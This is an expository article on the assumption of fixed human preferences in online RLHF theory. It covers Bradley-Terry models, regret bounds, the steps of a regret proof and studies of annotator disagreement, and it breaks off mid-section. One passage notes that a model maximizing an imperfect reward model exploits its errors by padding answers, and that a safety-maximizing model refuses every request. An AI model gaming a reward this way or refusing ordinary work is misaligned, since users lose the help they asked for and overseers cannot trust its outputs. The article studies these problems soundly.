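# The fixed preference model assumption in online learning from human feedback

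## How models learn from preference labels in rounds, and what regret measures

Most mathematical work on how language models learn from human feedback assumes that preferences are fixed. Under this assumption, every judgement used in training comes from the same unchanging set of probabilities, regardless of who makes it or when it enters training. Theorists rely on this assumption when they prove that a model can approach the best attainable behaviour after a manageable number of judgements.

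The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a standard pipeline with three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on example responses. They then ask people to compare pairs of the model's responses, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response they prefer. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

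A preference label is a binary record of which of two responses to the same prompt a human or an AI judge preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a data set of human judgements on several language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred its answer. The reward model learns only that the second response was preferred to the first.

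### One round of online learning

Theorists treat the language model as a policy, written π, which assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Online learning improves this policy in rounds. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each round starts with a random prompt, to which the current policy πₜ produces two responses. A judge compares them and returns a label. The algorithm adds the prompt, responses and label to the data set, refits the reward model to all the data collected so far, and derives the next policy πₜ₊₁ from the refitted model. Some algorithms take one response from the current policy and the other from the model as it was before training, which helps in certain proofs without changing the rest of the loop.

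Offline learning collects the data set once. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026), it differs from online learning only in which policy generates the responses. Offline responses all come from the initial policy, while online responses in round t come from πₜ, which depends on the labels from earlier rounds. The prompts have the same distribution in both cases, and so do the labels for a given prompt and its responses. In the theory, online learning therefore changes which pairs the judge sees but not how the judge labels a given pair.

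Practice often lies between the two. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, production systems seldom run the pipeline only once, because developers keep updating both the preference data and the reward models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a book with the same title as the survey by Liu and colleagues, Lambert (2026) explains that fresh data helps because models differ in their response patterns. Developers therefore learn more about the cases that matter for a model's next update from labels on its own recent outputs. He adds that there is little public documentation of this need.

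An experiment at Google DeepMind gives an idea of the possible savings. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma model with nine billion parameters in several ways. For the offline version they gathered all labels on the starting model's responses before training the policy. In a periodic version they retrained after every 400 batches of 64 labels, each time collecting new labels on the latest policy's responses. In the online versions they updated both the reward model and the policy after every batch. Their best online method also selects the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain under the current reward estimates. With fewer than 20,000 labels it matched offline training on 200,000. (Their forecast of a thousandfold saving at one million labels is an extrapolation from fitted curves.)

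The labels in these runs, however, came from a simulation rather than from people. A larger reward model that Google had trained on human judgements scored both responses, and a program converted the two scores into a probability and used it to draw the label at random. The experiment therefore satisfies the fixed-preference assumption by construction, and the tenfold saving is evidence about online learning when preferences stay fixed.

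### The preference model and the Bradley-Terry formula

A preference model, P*, takes a prompt x and two responses, y and y′, and gives the probability that the judge prefers y. Otherwise, the judge prefers y′. If P*(x, y, y′) is 0.7, three labels in ten will favour y′ in the long run, and the theory treats these as chance variation around a constant probability. Under the fixed-preference assumption, every label in every round is drawn from the same P*.

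P* could in principle hold a separate number for every pair of responses. Most of the theory assumes more structure, in the form of the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a scalar reward r*(x, y), a single number for its quality, and that only the difference between two rewards affects the label:

P*(x, y, y′) = σ( r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

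The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability between zero and one. If y has reward 3 and y′ has reward 1, the difference is 2, and the judge prefers y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 4 gives about 0.98. Rewards of 103 and 101 also give 0.88, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, labels can reveal only the differences between rewards, not their absolute level.

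The algorithm estimates the rewards by finding the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable. Each label contributes a loss of −log σ(gap), where the gap is the fitted reward of the preferred response minus that of the other. If the fitted gap is 2 in favour of y, a label for y adds a loss of about 0.13 and a label for y′ adds about 2.13. If 88 per cent of a long run of labels favour y, the average loss is lowest when the fitted gap is close to 2. The frequency of the labels therefore determines the size of the gap, provided that the probability of a label for y stays constant.

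Large gaps are hard to measure this way. At a gap of 8, the worse response wins about three labels in 10,000, and at a gap of 9 it wins about one, so telling these gaps apart takes many labels. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, note that all earlier guarantees for the Bradley-Terry model grow exponentially with the range of the rewards, and they regard this as intrinsic to the model.

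### What the policy has to maximize

One might expect the best policy to be the one that always returns the response with the highest reward. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue against that target. A model that maximizes a reward for safety tends to decline every request, and a model that maximizes an imperfect reward model tends to exploit its errors, for instance by padding answers with pleasing but irrelevant words. They therefore formulate RLHF with the objective that practitioners already used, the KL-regularized objective:

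J(π) = (average reward of π's responses) − β · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. KL(π, π₀) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π moves away from π₀. The coefficient β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Many papers write 1/η instead of β.

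The policy with the highest J gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by exp( r*(x, y) / β ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If two responses have rewards 2 and 0, the reference model produces them equally often, and β is 1, the best policy returns the better response 88 per cent of the time and has a J of about 1.43. A policy that always returned the better response would have a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.69, for a J of 1.31. The reference model has no penalty and a J of 1. With β at 10, the best policy would return the better response only 55 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.25, almost always.

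r* is unknown during training, so the algorithm applies the same formula to the fitted reward. The quality of the labels used to fit that reward limits the quality of the policy, and theorists need a measure of how much the algorithm loses while it learns.

### Static regret

That measure is regret. Let π* be the policy with the highest J. Static regret is the total shortfall against this one fixed policy over T rounds:

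Regret(T) = [J(π*) − J(π₁)] + [J(π*) − J(π₂)] + … + [J(π*) − J(π_T)]

In the example with β at 1, an algorithm that never moved from the reference model would fall short by 0.43 in every round, and its regret after a million rounds would be about 434,000. Its regret is linear in T because it learns nothing. An algorithm that learns has a smaller shortfall in later rounds, so its total regret grows more slowly than T, which is called sublinear regret. The average shortfall per round, which is the total divided by T, then shrinks towards zero. At least one of the policies along the way has a shortfall no larger than the average, so a developer who can evaluate them on held-out data can pick a policy whose shortfall also goes to zero.

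How fast this happens depends on the rate of growth. The figures below set all constants to one and use the natural logarithm.

| Growth of regret | Total after 1,000,000 rounds | Average per round |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| √T | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| log T | 13.8 | 0.000014 |

Halving the average shortfall takes four times as many labels if regret grows as √T, but only slightly more than twice as many if it grows as log T.

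Proven rates have improved over the past few years. XPO, an algorithm by Xie and colleagues, adds a term to the usual fitting step that lowers the probability of responses typical of the reference model, so that the policy explores others. They proved that, with high probability, the shortfall of the best policy it finds is at most of order √( C · log(N·T) · log²T / T ), times a factor for the range of the rewards. N is the number of candidate policies, and C measures how hard it is for a single distribution to cover all the responses those candidates might produce. Their proof bounds the average shortfall over all T rounds, so it also gives regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

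In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the rate to log T with an algorithm that has no exploration term and acts on its current best estimate. They proved this for the Bradley-Terry model and also for preference models without a scalar reward, where the best earlier result was of order √T. Kang obtained a total regret that stays below a constant however long training runs, but he defined regret differently, counting only whether the fitted reward ranks the best response first. He also assumed that the best response leads all others by a fixed margin under every reward function the algorithm considers.

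The table omits constants, which can matter more than the rates. The logarithmic bound of Wu and colleagues for general preference models includes a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. After a million rounds, log T is about 13.8, so the product is roughly 304,000, while √T is only 1,000. The factor seems to reflect a real difficulty. Xie and colleagues constructed a case with only two possible responses in which a common online method without an exploration term can stay at least 1/8 short of the best policy for the first ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. Logarithmic regret is therefore most informative when the penalty is strong enough to keep the policy fairly close to the reference model.

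All of these theorems compare the algorithm with a single π*, which makes sense as long as the preferences that define π* don't change. If they do, a benchmark that changes with them is more appropriate, and the algorithm's total shortfall against that benchmark is called dynamic regret.

### The dueling bandit problem

Many theorems about learning from preferences concern a simpler problem, the dueling bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A learner has a fixed list of K options, called arms, and in each round chooses two of them and observes which one wins. The problem has no prompt or reference model, and the list is short enough for the learner to try every pair. Xiong and colleagues trace the theory of RLHF back to this problem, which they describe as a simplified setting.

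*Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) defines the dueling bandit problem by a table of probabilities q(i, j), each the chance that arm i beats arm j. Regret in a round is the average margin by which the best arm would beat the two chosen arms, where the margin is the winning probability minus one half. If the best arm beats arm A with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.6, a round that compares A with B has a regret of (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. A round that compares the best arm with itself has zero regret but yields no information.

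Many algorithms for the problem compare arms until they have identified the best one with high probability, and then choose it twice in every remaining round. This strategy incurs little regret because the table of pairwise probabilities never changes. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explicitly assume that outcomes are "stationary and independent, both across actions and iterations", so a given pair has the same odds in every round, whatever happened before. They also warn that "best" is less obvious here than in problems with numerical rewards, since the table can contain cycles in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. The Bradley-Terry model excludes such cycles because it places every arm's reward on a single scale.

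### The assumption as theorists state it for online labels

Papers on language models usually state the same condition in half a sentence. Xie and colleagues first describe offline learning, with the standard assumption that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward function r. For the online loop, they note that in practice the labels come from people or from AI judges such as a larger language model. Their analysis assumes that the preferences in each round "follow the Bradley-Terry model in Eq. (1)", the formula they gave for the offline data set.

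The reward in that formula depends only on the prompt and the response, not on the round or the person who gives the label. Offline, the assumption covers one batch of labels on one model's responses, but online it has to hold throughout training, while the policy changes and the judge sees new kinds of responses. The XPO experiment does not test this, because a single preference model supplied the labels in all three training iterations.

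Writers on RLHF often describe human judgement quite differently. Liu and colleagues call the feedback noisy, subjective and heterogeneous across annotators. Lambert writes that reinforcement learning assumes stable rewards, whereas human preferences "constantly drift", and he objects to treating the many labels that one person gives in sequence as independent. These remarks leave open the empirical question of whether labels from people and AI judges satisfy the assumption, and the mathematical question of whether the regret guarantees depend on it or would hold under a weaker one.

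## What the assumption says and which steps of a regret proof use it

Different steps of a regret proof rely on different claims about the labels. Real labels may satisfy some of these claims and violate others, so it matters which step depends on which claim.

### Five claims about the labels

A label is 1 if the judge prefers y and 0 if the judge prefers y′. The history is all prompts, responses and labels from earlier rounds. The claims of the standard theorems are given below in these terms.

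| Claim | Statement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Given the history and the pair on display, the expected value of the label is P*(x, y, y′) | A tired annotator repeats the previous answer |
| Constancy | P* is the same function in every round | Opinion on a public question shifts during training |
| Bradley-Terry form | P* is the logistic function of a difference between two scalar rewards | Preferences run in a cycle |
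| Realizability | P*, or the reward behind it, belongs to the class of functions that the algorithm searches | Annotators care about a feature that no function in the class can express |
| Shared target | The score that defines regret comes from the same P* that generates the labels | Annotators reward confident answers, while the developer wants correct ones |

Accuracy and constancy make up the fixed-preference assumption, and most theorems also assume the other three. Accuracy concerns one round at a time. If people's preferences change halfway through training, every label may still be accurate for that round's preference model, in which case only constancy fails.

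Accuracy is also a weaker condition than independence. In online learning, earlier labels influence which pair appears in round t. The proofs allow this because they require only that the label in round t have the right expected value given the history and the pair.

### How errors in the fit turn into regret

Wu and colleagues proved their logarithmic bound for a simple algorithm. Each round, it samples one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, and obtains a label. It selects the function from a finite class of N candidates that makes all the labels so far most probable. It then adopts the policy that would be best if that function were correct. In the Bradley-Terry version, which is easier to follow, the candidates are reward functions with values between 0 and 1.

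The proof begins with the shortfall in a single round. Write r̂ for the fitted reward, and define the gap error of a pair as the fitted reward gap minus the true one:

gap error = [ r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) ] − [ r*(x, y) − r*(x, y′) ]

The shortfall J(π*) − J(πₜ) is at most 1/β times the average squared error in the reward gaps. Only gaps matter because adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt leaves the policy unchanged.

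The fast rate comes from the loss depending on the square of the estimation error. In the earlier example, with rewards of 2 and 0 and β at 1, a fitted gap of 1.8 instead of 2 gives a policy that falls short of the best one by 0.0023. With a fitted gap of 1.9, the shortfall is 0.00055, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a quarter. After t labels, the squared error of an estimate is typically proportional to 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about log T. Without the KL penalty, the loss is typically proportional to the error itself, which shrinks like 1/√t, and those terms add up to order √T.

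This step requires the r* that the labels estimate to be the same r* that appears in J. If the labels imply a gap of 1 between the two responses but the gap is 2 by the developer's standard, the fitted gap converges to 1. The policy then loses 0.083 per round by the developer's standard, or about 83,000 over a million rounds, and more labels do not reduce the loss.

### Why the fit is close to the truth on past pairs

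The next step is to show that the fitted function cannot be far from P* on the pairs that the judge has already labelled. Consider a wrong candidate P. For each label, divide the probability that P assigned to the observed outcome by the probability that P* assigned to it, and take the square root. Write p and p* for the two functions' probabilities that the judge prefers y. If the label is accurate, the expected value of the square root is

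p* · √( p / p* ) + (1 − p*) · √( (1 − p) / (1 − p*) )

This number is below 1 whenever p differs from p*. If p* is 0.7 and p is 0.6, it is 0.9945. Over 1,000 such rounds, the expected product of the square roots falls to 0.004, so the wrong candidate is very unlikely to assign the observed labels as high a probability as P* does. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives a bound on the chance of this happening. Making the bound hold for all N candidates and all T rounds at once only adds a factor of N·T inside a logarithm.

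The expected value stays below 1 because P* is accurate. If the judge instead prefers y with probability 0.6 while P* is 0.7, the same calculation gives 1.017 per round. The expected product over 1,000 rounds is then about 30 million, so evidence builds up in favour of the wrong candidate.

Realizability enters next. The algorithm selects the candidate that explains the labels best. If P* is among the candidates, the selected one explains the labels at least as well as P*, and the argument above forces it to be close to P* on past pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round t,

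sum over past pairs of [ P̂(pair) − P*(pair) ]² ≤ c · log( N·T / δ )

where P̂ is the fitted function and c is a small constant. With a million candidates, a million rounds and δ at 0.01, the logarithm is about 32. Taking c as 2, this leaves a typical error of 0.008 on each of a million pairs.

If P* is not among the candidates, the fit converges to the candidate that best approximates P* on the pairs in the data. As the policy improves, those pairs change, so the best approximation changes too, and its error may not shrink.

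The preferences need to stay constant because the sum compares the fit with one function on all past pairs. Suppose the judge prefers y with probability 0.8 for the first 10,000 showings of a pair, and with probability 0.2 after that. A fit to all the labels still favours y for another 10,000 showings, because the old labels count as much as the new ones.

The bound so far concerns probabilities, and the Bradley-Terry form turns it into a bound on gap errors. For rewards between 0 and 1 the slope of σ is at least 0.197, so an error of 0.01 in the probability corresponds to an error of at most about 0.05 in the gap. (The printed proof omits an exponent of one half in the likelihood argument and a square in this conversion. Both omissions affect constants and leave the rate as it is.)

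### From past pairs to new ones: the eluder dimension

The error can be small on past pairs but large on the next pair, which may be unlike any of them. Xiong and colleagues explain the remedy as dividing the error that two candidate functions could show on new data by the error they show on old data, and asking how often this ratio can be large.

Wu and colleagues define the squared ratio for the pair in round t as

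Uₜ² = largest value of [ f − g on the new pair ]² / ( λ + sum over past pairs of [ f − g ]² )

where f and g range over all candidates and λ is a positive constant that keeps the denominator away from zero. (In the Bradley-Terry version, f and g stand for the reward gaps that two candidates assign.) Uₜ is large if two candidates agree on everything seen so far and still disagree about the new pair. The eluder dimension d is the largest total that min(1, Uₜ²) can reach over any sequence of T pairs. Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced the idea in 2013.

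Suppose the judge sees only one pair, whose preference probability could be anything from 0 to 1. With λ at 1, the squared ratio in round t is 1/t, and the eluder dimension after a million rounds is 14.4. With 1,000 pairs whose probabilities are unrelated, the dimension after the same number of rounds is about 7,500, because the learner must learn each probability separately. A language model has far too many possible responses to learn every pair this way, so the candidates must share structure that lets the learner apply what it learns about one pair to others.

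Xiong and colleagues assume such a structure, in which the reward is a weighted sum of a fixed number of known features. They cite a lemma for this linear case that limits the number of rounds in which the ratio can exceed a given threshold. With λ at 1, the ratio exceeds 0.1 in at most about 1,400 rounds per feature, however long training lasts.

The fitted function and P* are both candidates, so the squared error between them on the new pair is at most Uₜ² times the sum of λ and their squared errors on past pairs. The previous step bounded that sum. This step also needs realizability, because the ratio covers only functions in the class. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7, B beats C with probability 0.7, and C beats A with probability 0.7. A Bradley-Terry fit to comparisons of A with B and of B with C reproduces both probabilities exactly. It then predicts that A beats C with probability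 0.84, when the true figure is 0.3, so the error on the new pair is more than one half even though the error on past pairs is zero.

This step also requires P* to stay fixed. Past labels limit how far the fitted model can be from the P* that generated them, and that limit helps with the new pair only if P* has not changed.

### Adding up the rounds

The error bound covers pairs that the algorithm displays, but the shortfall in the first step is an average over responses from a policy between the fitted one and the best one. The KL penalty allows the proof to apply the bound to that average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every candidate for the best policy gives each response between exp(−1/β) and exp(1/β) times its probability under the reference model. Responses that are likely under the best policy therefore also appear in the algorithm's own samples, though perhaps less often, so the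 algorithm needs no exploration term. This step uses only the range of the rewards and the form of the policies, and none of the five claims.

The squared errors in all T rounds then add up to at most d times the logarithm from the likelihood argument, and the proof ends with

Regret(T) ≤ (4/β) · exp(2/β + 1) · d · log( N·T / δ )

Since d grows like log T even for a single pair, the product is, strictly speaking, of order (log T)². Wu and colleagues treat d as a property of the class and give the rate as log T.

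The constant in the regret bound is about 80 at β = 1 and about 53 billion at β = 0.1. Any policy the algorithm can choose has regret of at most 2 per round, so at β = 0.1 the bound adds no information until training has run for tens of billions of rounds. The factor appears in the theorem in the abbreviated form exp(1/β), which is much smaller. In simulations with six possible responses and β = 1, the algorithm's total regret was only slightly higher than that of methods with an exploration term. The simulations drew labels from a fixed P* in the candidate class, so they test the regret rate but not the assumption.

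### What the proof does not need

The argument does not require the labels to come from one person. Suppose a developer draws an annotator at random each round from a pool that does not change. Given the history and the pair, the expected label is the probability that an annotator drawn from the pool favours y. This population preference is a fixed function of the prompt and the two responses, so accuracy and constancy both hold, however much the annotators disagree. The pool may differ between prompts, for example with doctors judging medical answers, as long as the rule for assigning annotators stays the same.

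But accuracy depends on drawing the annotator afresh for each label. Suppose a pool has two groups of equal size, and on a certain kind of question one group prefers the shorter response 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, so the population preference is 0.5. If one annotator answers two such questions in a row and prefers the shorter response the first time, they probably belong to the first group. The expected value of the second label is then 0.82 instead of 0.5, so accuracy fails even though the pool hasn't changed. The fit can still approach the population preference, but how fast it does so depends more on the number of annotators than on the number of labels.

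Every candidate preference model in the general version satisfies P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y) = 1, which rules out a judge who is more likely to prefer a response when it comes first. This is a smaller problem, because showing the responses in random order fixes it. If such a judge prefers y with probability 0.8 when y comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the average over both orders is 0.7 for y and 0.3 for y′.

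The proof can also work without the Bradley-Terry form. This matters for mixed pools, because a population preference generally lacks that form even if every annotator has it. In Wu and colleagues' version for preference models with no scalar reward, the likelihood argument and the eluder dimension carry over with probabilities in place of reward gaps, and the conversion through the slope of σ is no longer needed. But the target must change from the policy with the highest average reward to the equilibrium of a game between two policies. An error in the fit then affects both the learner's policy and the opponent that would exploit it best. The regret bound keeps the same rate in T, but bounding the effect on the opponent makes the constant in the last line of the proof much larger. It is about 130,000 at β = 1 and grows like exp(9/β) for small β.

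### Assumptions and rates in other online results

A restriction on the range of the rewards is easy to overlook, but it limits how strongly one response can be preferred to another. If Bradley-Terry rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can beat another with probability above about 73 per cent. A question with one correct answer needs a wider range, because a winning probability of 99 per cent requires a reward gap of about 4.6. Older guarantees weaken quickly as the range grows.

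In the analysis by Xiong and colleagues, reaching a shortfall of ε takes about d²/(γ²ε²) labels, where d is now the number of features and γ is the smallest slope of σ. The factor 1/γ² is 26 if the bound B on the size of the reward parameters is 1, and about 23,000 if B is 5. Their algorithm compares the current best policy with a second policy, chosen to be as informative as possible without getting too far from the first. If good offline data is available, the second response can come from a reference policy.

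Xie and colleagues replace the linear reward with a condition on policies: the best policy must belong to the class that the algorithm searches. Each policy of the exponential form corresponds to a reward, so this is a form of realizability. They also limit how far any policy's probabilities can depart from those of the reference model. Their proof has the same outline as the one above, with their coverage measure C in place of the eluder dimension. It bounds the shortfall by an error that is not squared, which gives the slower rate of order √T. Their bound avoids the factor exp(1/β) but contains exp(2·Rmax), where Rmax is the range of the rewards. At the range of 4.6 that a 99 per cent preference requires, this factor multiplies the error by about 9,800 and the number of labels needed for a given error by about 96 million.

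*Avoiding exp(Rmax) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that an algorithm can avoid the exponential dependence on Rmax, which Xie and colleagues considered intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues trace the problem to the choice of the second response. If that response is poor, a good answer and an excellent one both beat it almost every time, so the labels hardly distinguish them. If both responses are strong, the comparison falls where σ is steep, and the winning probability is more sensitive to differences in reward. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore works in intervals. A fixed policy supplies the second response throughout each interval, and the policy learned by the end of the interval supplies it in the next. A lemma shows that if a response leads its opponent by no more than 1 in reward, its shortfall in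 reward is at most 20·Rmax times its shortfall in winning probability. The number of labels then grows only polynomially with Rmax. Unlike the other results, SE-POPO aims at the highest reward without a KL penalty.

Kang proves his constant bound differently. Besides the fixed margin for the best response under every candidate reward, he assumes that the class of candidates is compact, which roughly means that finitely many of them approximate all the rest to any desired precision. Each candidate then either ranks the right response first for almost every prompt or incurs at least a fixed loss. Candidates with the wrong ranking also fit the labels worse by a fixed amount, so the probability of selecting one falls exponentially with the number of labels, and the expected losses have a finite sum.

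That sum can be enormous, since it contains a factor of exp(8B/β), where B is now the largest absolute value of the rewards. It also depends heavily on fixed preferences, because if the best responses kept changing, each change would add new losses and the total could not stay bounded. In Kang's simulation, the loss per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. However, he notes that the class his program searched violates the margin condition, because it includes a reward function under which all responses tie. The run therefore shows the predicted pattern but does not meet the theorem's conditions.

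The table lists what each result assumes in addition to accuracy, constancy and a shared target. Rates omit logarithmic factors other than log T.

| Result | Further assumptions | What the result bounds | Rate | Potentially dominant factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Bradley-Terry; reward linear in d features | Shortfall of the best policy found | d²/(γ²ε²) labels for a shortfall of ε | 1/γ², exponential in the size of the reward parameters |
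| Xie and colleagues | Bradley-Terry; best policy in the class; bounded probability ratios | Shortfall of the best policy found | C/ε² labels for a shortfall of ε | exp(4·Rmax) |
| Chen and colleagues | Bradley-Terry; rewards within a range Rmax | Shortfall in reward, without KL penalty | Labels polynomial in Rmax | None exponential in Rmax |
| Wu and colleagues, with rewards | Bradley-Terry; rewards from 0 to 1; r* in a finite class | Static regret | d · log T | exp(2/β) |
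| Wu and colleagues, without rewards | P* in a finite class | Regret against the equilibrium | d · log T | exp(9/β) |
| Kang | Bradley-Terry; r* in a compact class; fixed margin for the best response | Regret of the top-ranked response | Constant | exp(8B/β) |

All of these results still assume constancy, which in practice may have to hold over a long period and across several groups of annotators. Xiong and colleagues report that the projects behind Claude and Llama 2 typically collected new labels in weekly cycles. For Llama 2, Meta began with 1.5 million open-source comparisons, kept them in the training data throughout, and added about 1.4 million new ones. Fitting a single reward to such a mixture assumes that the labels in the open-source data and those from Meta's later annotators come from the same P*.

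## When annotators disagree with one another

A preference data set usually pools labels from many people, who often choose differently between the same two responses. This disagreement alone doesn't violate the fixed-preference assumption, because a single P* with a value of 0.7 also produces it. For the theorems, it matters whether annotators differ in lasting ways and, if they do, what a single model learns from their pooled labels.

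### How often annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two data sets in which several people had judged every pair. Four annotators compared each of the roughly 10,000 pairs in MultiPref. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators gave each response a score from 1 to 5, and the difference between the scores serves as the preference. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them reported a tie or only a slight preference. By this measure 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11 and 15 per cent of all pairs, respectively, annotators held significant preferences in opposite directions. (The public version of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, and the researchers put them back.)

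To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each data set and listed ten causes. Three researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each. Length was the most common cause, playing a role in 38 per cent of the MultiPref pairs and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers had 356 and 53 words. Formatting played a role in 20 and 32 per cent of pairs, and prompts with more than one sensible reading in 20 and 22 per cent. Errors in the responses, which some annotators may miss and others may weigh differently, played a role in 14 and 24 per cent. A pair can have several causes, so the figures overlap.

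Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotators' mistakes. Their classification only partly supports this, because it rests on the researchers' own reading of the pairs, on which they agreed moderately (Cohen's kappa was just under 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Also, when two responses differ in length, annotators may disagree because their settled tastes differ or because individual annotators are undecided.

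*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reports hesitation of this kind in an experiment. The researchers recruited 300 people online to compare 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data, with three people assigned to each pair. The screen blurred all text except where the participant held the mouse, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long. Participants who went back and forth between the two responses disagreed with others more often. Those who disagreed also read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315 for those who agreed. Many participants skipped the end of a response, especially the one they rejected. These differences are small, but they suggest that some labels depend on chance and incomplete reading.

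Agreement in this experiment was low. Krippendorff's alpha (one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to disagreement expected by chance) was 0.25. The new labels matched the original ones 59 per cent of the time. Bai and colleagues, who published the original data, had reported 63 per cent agreement with their annotators.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared groups of annotators instead of individuals. Trained in-house annotators and members of the general public judged 209 pairs, with ties allowed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70 per cent of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5 per cent, or about nine pairs. On the rest, one group called a tie and the other preferred one of the pair. The questions included mathematics and logic, where taste matters less than in open-ended requests.

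Yan and colleagues also report that the trained annotators agreed with an AI judge, built mainly on GPT-4, 64 per cent of the time. They present this as a drop from the 70 per cent agreement between the human groups, but the two figures are not comparable because the AI judge labelled only 85 pairs, which the team selected with a focus on cases where the human groups disagreed. On those pairs, the AI judge agreed with the public group 44 per cent of the time.

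### What an agreement rate can prove

Suppose that every annotator prefers y to y′ with the same probability p. Two annotators agree if both choose y or both choose y′, so

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

The 63 per cent agreement rate from Bai and colleagues corresponds to a p of about 0.755, or a Bradley-Terry reward gap of 1.13. We would therefore expect this rate if all annotators shared a single preference model and the typical gap was modest. An alpha of 0.25 gives almost the same result. If both labels are equally common, chance agreement is 50 per cent, so the agreement rate is 62.5 per cent and p is 0.75.

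The share of pairs on which annotators disagree does not by itself show that their preferences differ. If four annotators each independently prefer the first response with the same probability p, they disagree with probability 1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴. Ignoring ties, the 39 per cent of pairs with disagreement in MultiPref is consistent with a common p of about 0.88. The share also rises with the number of annotators per pair, even if their preferences stay the same.

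In real data, p varies between pairs, and the agreement rate then depends only on the average of p(1 − p). A more serious ambiguity is how preferences differ between annotators. The following pools of annotators all prefer y with probability 0.755 overall.

| Pool | Two annotators agree | One annotator gives the same label twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers y with probability 0.755 | 63% | 63% |
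| Half prefer y with probability 0.95, half with 0.56 | 63% | 71% |
| 75.5% always choose y, the others always y′ | 63% | 100% |

The agreement figures above all compare different annotators or different groups, so they are consistent with any of these pools. The strong opposite preferences that Zhang and colleagues found are better evidence of lasting differences, because people who choose almost at random would be more likely to report a slight preference. But they don't show how much of the disagreement is lasting.

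### Which designs can tell chance from lasting difference

*What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a workshop paper by Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), works out what can be learned from different kinds of label. Anonymous labels, one per annotator, determine the population preference for a pair and nothing else about the pool, so no statistical test on them can distinguish the rows of the table, however many labels it uses.

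Researchers can measure lasting differences between annotators by asking each one the same question twice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the rate at which two people disagree, minus the rate at which one person contradicts themselves, measures these differences exactly. The gap equals twice the variance, across the pool, of each annotator's personal probability of preferring y. In the middle row of the table, the personal probabilities of 0.95 and 0.56 have a variance of 0.038, so the two agreement rates differ by 7.6 percentage points.

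A forced choice can also hide annotators who have no preference. If half of all labels favour y, the annotators may each be choosing at random, they may be split into two firmly opposed camps, or they may find the responses equally good and pick one because the form requires it. Repeated labels from the same annotators reveal the opposed camps, but separating the other two cases requires an option to abstain or declare a tie.

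The designs require a lot of data to classify a single question. By the theorem, about 15,000 repeated pairs of labels and 61,000 anonymous labels are enough to classify it correctly with 95 per cent confidence when its true values lie 0.1 from the thresholds. Fewer would probably suffice, since 512 anonymous labels per question and at most 64 of each other kind gave reliable classification in the paper's simulations, with a slightly wider margin. A developer who only wants the average over a large data set needs much less data. The formula is a difference between two rates, so it also holds for averages over questions, and one repeated label per question is enough.

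The proof assumes that, given a person's taste, their two labels are independent. If an annotator remembers the first answer and repeats it, random variation will look like a lasting difference in taste between annotators. A change of mind between the two sessions has the opposite effect, making a real difference look like random variation.

### Why a pool of Bradley-Terry annotators lacks the Bradley-Terry form

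The regret proof allows for a mixed pool, but the population preference generally lacks the Bradley-Terry form. A small example shows why.

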